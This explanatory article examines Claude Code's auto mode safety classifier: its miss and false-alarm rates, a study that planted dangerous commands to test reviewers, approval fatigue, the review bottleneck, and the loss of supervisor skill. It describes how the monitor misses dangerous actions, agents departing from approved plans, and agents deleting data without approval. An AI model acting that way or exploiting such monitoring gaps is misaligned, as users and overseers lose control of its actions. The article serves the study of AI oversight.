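| Check | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked (10,000 actions) | Real dangerous actions missed (52) | Simulated data leaks missed (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Quick filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous. Over 100,000 actions, the filter alone would wrongly block about 8,500 and miss about 7 of the 100 dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier would wrongly block about 400 and miss 17. Anthropic accepts ten more misses to avoid about 8,100 false alarms, which makes sense only if one miss does less harm than about 780 false alarms. A false alarm usually makes Claude retry once, while a miss might destroy a company's database.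 Anthropic chose this balance for everyone, although customers can add stricter rules.

Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the 52 cases came from real work. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic's staff examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented.

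Each of the 52 cases Anthropic found was an action that an employee had refused or that someone flagged afterwards. If an employee approved a dangerous command and nobody noticed the damage, it could not enter the set, which is another form of selective labels. The test therefore measures the classifier only on mistakes that people recognised, and its miss rate on the others is unknown.

### One dangerous command among many

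Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see, and takes this as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people click through prompts without reading them. The approval rate alone can't prove this, because if 5 of every 1,000 commands were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5% of them. Finding out whether users are paying attention requires planting bad commands among the prompts and checking whether users reject them, similar to how airports test their screeners.

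Anthropic ran such a test through a research vendor, which recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. They worked on a project created for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command did not run even if the tester approved it. The testers refused the command 143 times, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked the same commands 937 times, or 89%.

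Anthropic also reported how often the two disagreed, which is enough to reconstruct the full comparison.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If the testers and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. The testers would have added almost nothing, because they caught only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Under the review rule, a reviewer who catches so few of the system's errors is hardly worth her time. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous and each prompt takes five seconds, a reviewer with the testers' overall detection rate would spend about ten hours answering prompts for every dangerous command she stopped.

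Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who get through 50 prompts may also be those who click fastest from the start. This could account for some of the drop unless every tester was equally likely to see the dangerous command early or late.

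### Limits of the tests

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so they had less reason to be careful than a programmer whose company's database is at stake. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful than usual. The dangerous commands were also obvious. In real work, a command may be dangerous only because of something the user knows, such as which of two similarly named databases holds customers' orders. People might do better than the classifier on those commands, but a study in an invented project cannot test that.

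Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the 13.6% has two possible explanations. Every tester might have had about a one-in-seven chance of noticing, or one tester in seven might have been a careful reader who would have caught nearly every dangerous command. In the second case, auto mode is an improvement for most people and a slight loss for the careful ones. Planting several dangerous commands per tester would have shown which explanation was closer to the truth.

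The study of the testers also doesn't report how many safe commands each side stopped. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% false-alarm rate fills part of this gap, but it comes from Anthropic's own employees and an earlier version. At Gusto, which makes software for small businesses, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included a block, which Anthropic cites as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a 0.4% false-alarm rate, false alarms alone would cause a block in about 10% of sessions with 26 checked actions.

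Anthropic compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how clearly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

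However, users chose the mode themselves, and may have based the choice on risk. Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode and checks each action by hand when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, and some of the gap will come from the type of work.

The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. Suppose Anthropic's systems flag 1,000 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 3,000 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions. Of those, 63 manual sessions and 72 auto mode sessions would be harmful, making auto mode slightly worse overall. If the systems flag both kinds equally often, auto mode is clearly better. Longer sessions give an agent more chances to do harm, so a lower rate in auto mode would be more impressive if its sessions were longer. The share of sessions flagged in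 each mode would settle which is better overall, but Anthropic has not published it.

Anthropic sells Claude and benefits when people give it longer tasks, and it produced or paid for nearly all of this evidence. Outside firms that it hired or worked with also tested auto mode against simulated attacks, with generally favourable results. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past it and has asked for more independent confirmation.

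A user who rarely reads the permission prompts probably gains from auto mode, but Anthropic conceded in its engineering post that it is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. A default applies to both kinds of user, so the careful ones have to know to change it.

### Approving plans instead of steps

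Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting a task, compared with 3% of single actions. A plan comes once, in ordinary language, when the user has just been thinking about the task. It also involves choices the user has opinions about, such as whether to repair an old checkout page or replace it. A permission prompt for the fortieth command interrupts other work and may require technical knowledge to understand.

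If a task produces 100 permission prompts and the user spends three seconds on each, the user could read a one-page plan properly in the same five minutes. Reading the plan would probably give the user more influence on the result.

But users may reject a plan because it is too elaborate, leaves out a feature or uses an unfamiliar tool, so the 39% does not mean that they catch dangers in plans 13 times as often as in commands. Refusing a plan is also easy, since nothing has happened yet. And a plan to "test the new checkout page" may be sensible, while the harm comes from a command that runs the test on the live shop.

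Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out this weakness in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, citing research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. If the agent changes course after the user approves the plan, it does work the user didn't approve. Plan approval therefore depends on a check of the later steps, which the classifier provides in auto mode.

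This division matches how people already use the software. In a study of Claude sessions over seven months, Anthropic found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Users therefore give up much of their authority over execution, where an agent can delete, publish or overwrite things.

### More code than people can review

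Programmers can also check an agent's work when it is finished. In most companies, a programmer submits a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the shared code. Several companies that use auto mode rely on this step. At Nuro, Zhou started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three pull requests the next morning. Anthropic reports that users of auto mode on its business plans produce about 25% more pull requests, though again these users chose the mode themselves.

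*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed an unnamed software company whose chief technology officer asked in June 2025 for twice as many completed pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, and Claude Code soon became the main one. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company nearly doubled its output per developer in the tenth month after the announcement.

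The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times over early 2025, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed automatically rose from about 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. About half still received human approval with no comment.

Reviewers did more work than before, even though they reviewed a smaller share of pull requests. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, the company later had 310. Based on the published percentages, the number with some human review rose from 89 to about 211, and the number with written comments rose from 39 to about 65. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99.

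He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change did not rise, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. Much of the earlier human review may have added little, or the automated reviewers may have replaced it well. But the study could not measure security faults, outages or code that becomes hard to maintain, which may take longer to appear. Developers chose when to start using AI, and the results come from one company with generous budgets, so other companies may see smaller gains in output.

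AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author. The company's target counted only completed pull requests, so it measured the gain in output but not the review queue.

Anthropic has met the same constraint among its own staff, who use auto mode by default. In June 2026 it said human code review had become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), published four months later, reports that by August, agents that employees directed interactively were working six hours for every hour employees worked. At that ratio, an employee who did nothing but supervise could give each hour of agent work ten minutes of attention. Even outside technical jobs, reading everything their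 agents wrote would take employees half their working week.

Staff respond with what Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work", which includes building tools to see what agents are doing and monitoring their progress. Meta-work rose from 10% of interactive AI sessions in autumn 2025 to 22% in spring 2026, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. These are shares of sessions, not of working hours. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune's *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* that the median employee also spends 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier.

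Press accounts disagree about another of the figures. Business Today wrote that agents spend around 80% of their session time waiting for a person, while Fortune's summary attributed 80% of session delays to such waiting. The first version would mean that an agent works for about 12 minutes of an hour-long session. Either way, a company that wants more from its agents has a strong reason to remove these waits, and permission prompts are among the easiest to remove.

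### Whether supervising agents erodes judgement

Mitchell and colleagues argue that people who supervise agents gradually lose the skills they need to supervise them. The user wants the task finished but must also stop to check it. The agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than she can read them, so she learns to judge by quick signs, such as a confident summary or a passed test. She also does less of the work herself and loses practice at it, as Bainbridge's operators did.

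If a developer trains an agent by treating a user's approval as evidence that it did well, a tired user who approves everything will reward plans that are easy to approve. A system that learned from the approvals in the study of 1,053 testers would have recorded 86% of the dangerous commands as acceptable. Anthropic avoids the worst of this problem for the classifier by relying on logged incidents and separate test sets, though somebody still has to notice the incidents.

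This position paper reports no new experiment, and the evidence it cites on lost skill comes from several fields. Direct measurements remain rare, and the one of endoscopists working without their software is a single study. The paper responds to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. It argues that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, whereas an agent asks them to authorise a series of actions while it is still carrying them out.

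Some of its remedies resemble auto mode. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that machines check whatever does not require judgement and that people save their attention for decisions that do. Other proposals go further. Companies could regularly plant known errors to test reviewers, ask people to write down their own view before they see the agent's, have programmers do some work without AI, and separate the person who approves the work from the person who benefits from it. Testing reviewers also carries a risk, because an employer could use the results to judge staff.

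The two positions differ most over what happens when control returns to the user. In auto mode, a person may see no prompts for hours and then receive one about an action that the classifier has blocked repeatedly. She may not remember what the agent was doing, and the decision is harder than the average one she used to approve. But she may also pay more attention to a single prompt after three quiet hours than to the sixtieth in an hour. Anthropic's study tested only people who were seeing prompts regularly. A second study could test this case by planting a dangerous command in the first prompt after a long unattended run.

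### Who writes the rules, and who answers

Anthropic now makes most of the choices that determine what Claude Code may do alone. It writes the template, the default rules and the limits of three and twenty blocks, and it decides when to release a new version. Auto mode ignores broad permissions the user set earlier, such as one that allows any command, because they would let actions skip the classifier. The classifier is also meant never to approve sending code or secrets outside, so a user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

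Customers control a second layer of rules. They can specify which servers and services the classifier should trust, add actions to block, and list exceptions. Administrators can set the default for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, made auto mode the default for all 550 employees. Evan Magnussen, who manages its platform engineering, configured his own settings so that Claude cannot send messages or emails to other people without asking. Engineers at Nuro block the most destructive commands outright.

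A programmer still approves the plan and can switch modes unless an administrator has restricted the choice. But in auto mode she can no longer refuse a single command when it comes up, so she has to foresee it and write a rule, or notice it afterwards in the results. The person best able to foresee it may be a security engineer who has never seen the project.

Anthropic says auto mode reduces risk for most users without eliminating it. The working assumption, in Kunsman's words, is that "you're still responsible for what happens". This is reasonable when an experienced engineer has chosen the mode for a particular task and can switch it off. It is harder to apply to a new user for whom auto mode was already on. If the agent deletes a colleague's data with a command nobody approved, the user contributed by giving the instruction, the employer by allowing the mode, and Anthropic by building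 a classifier that let the command through.

Garner tries to make the question answerable by recording what its agents do and giving staff standard workflows. Magnussen said it would be very dangerous to let everyone build their own without such records. These measures let the company find out afterwards which instruction led to the damage and which rule should have stopped it, but they do not put a person back into each decision.
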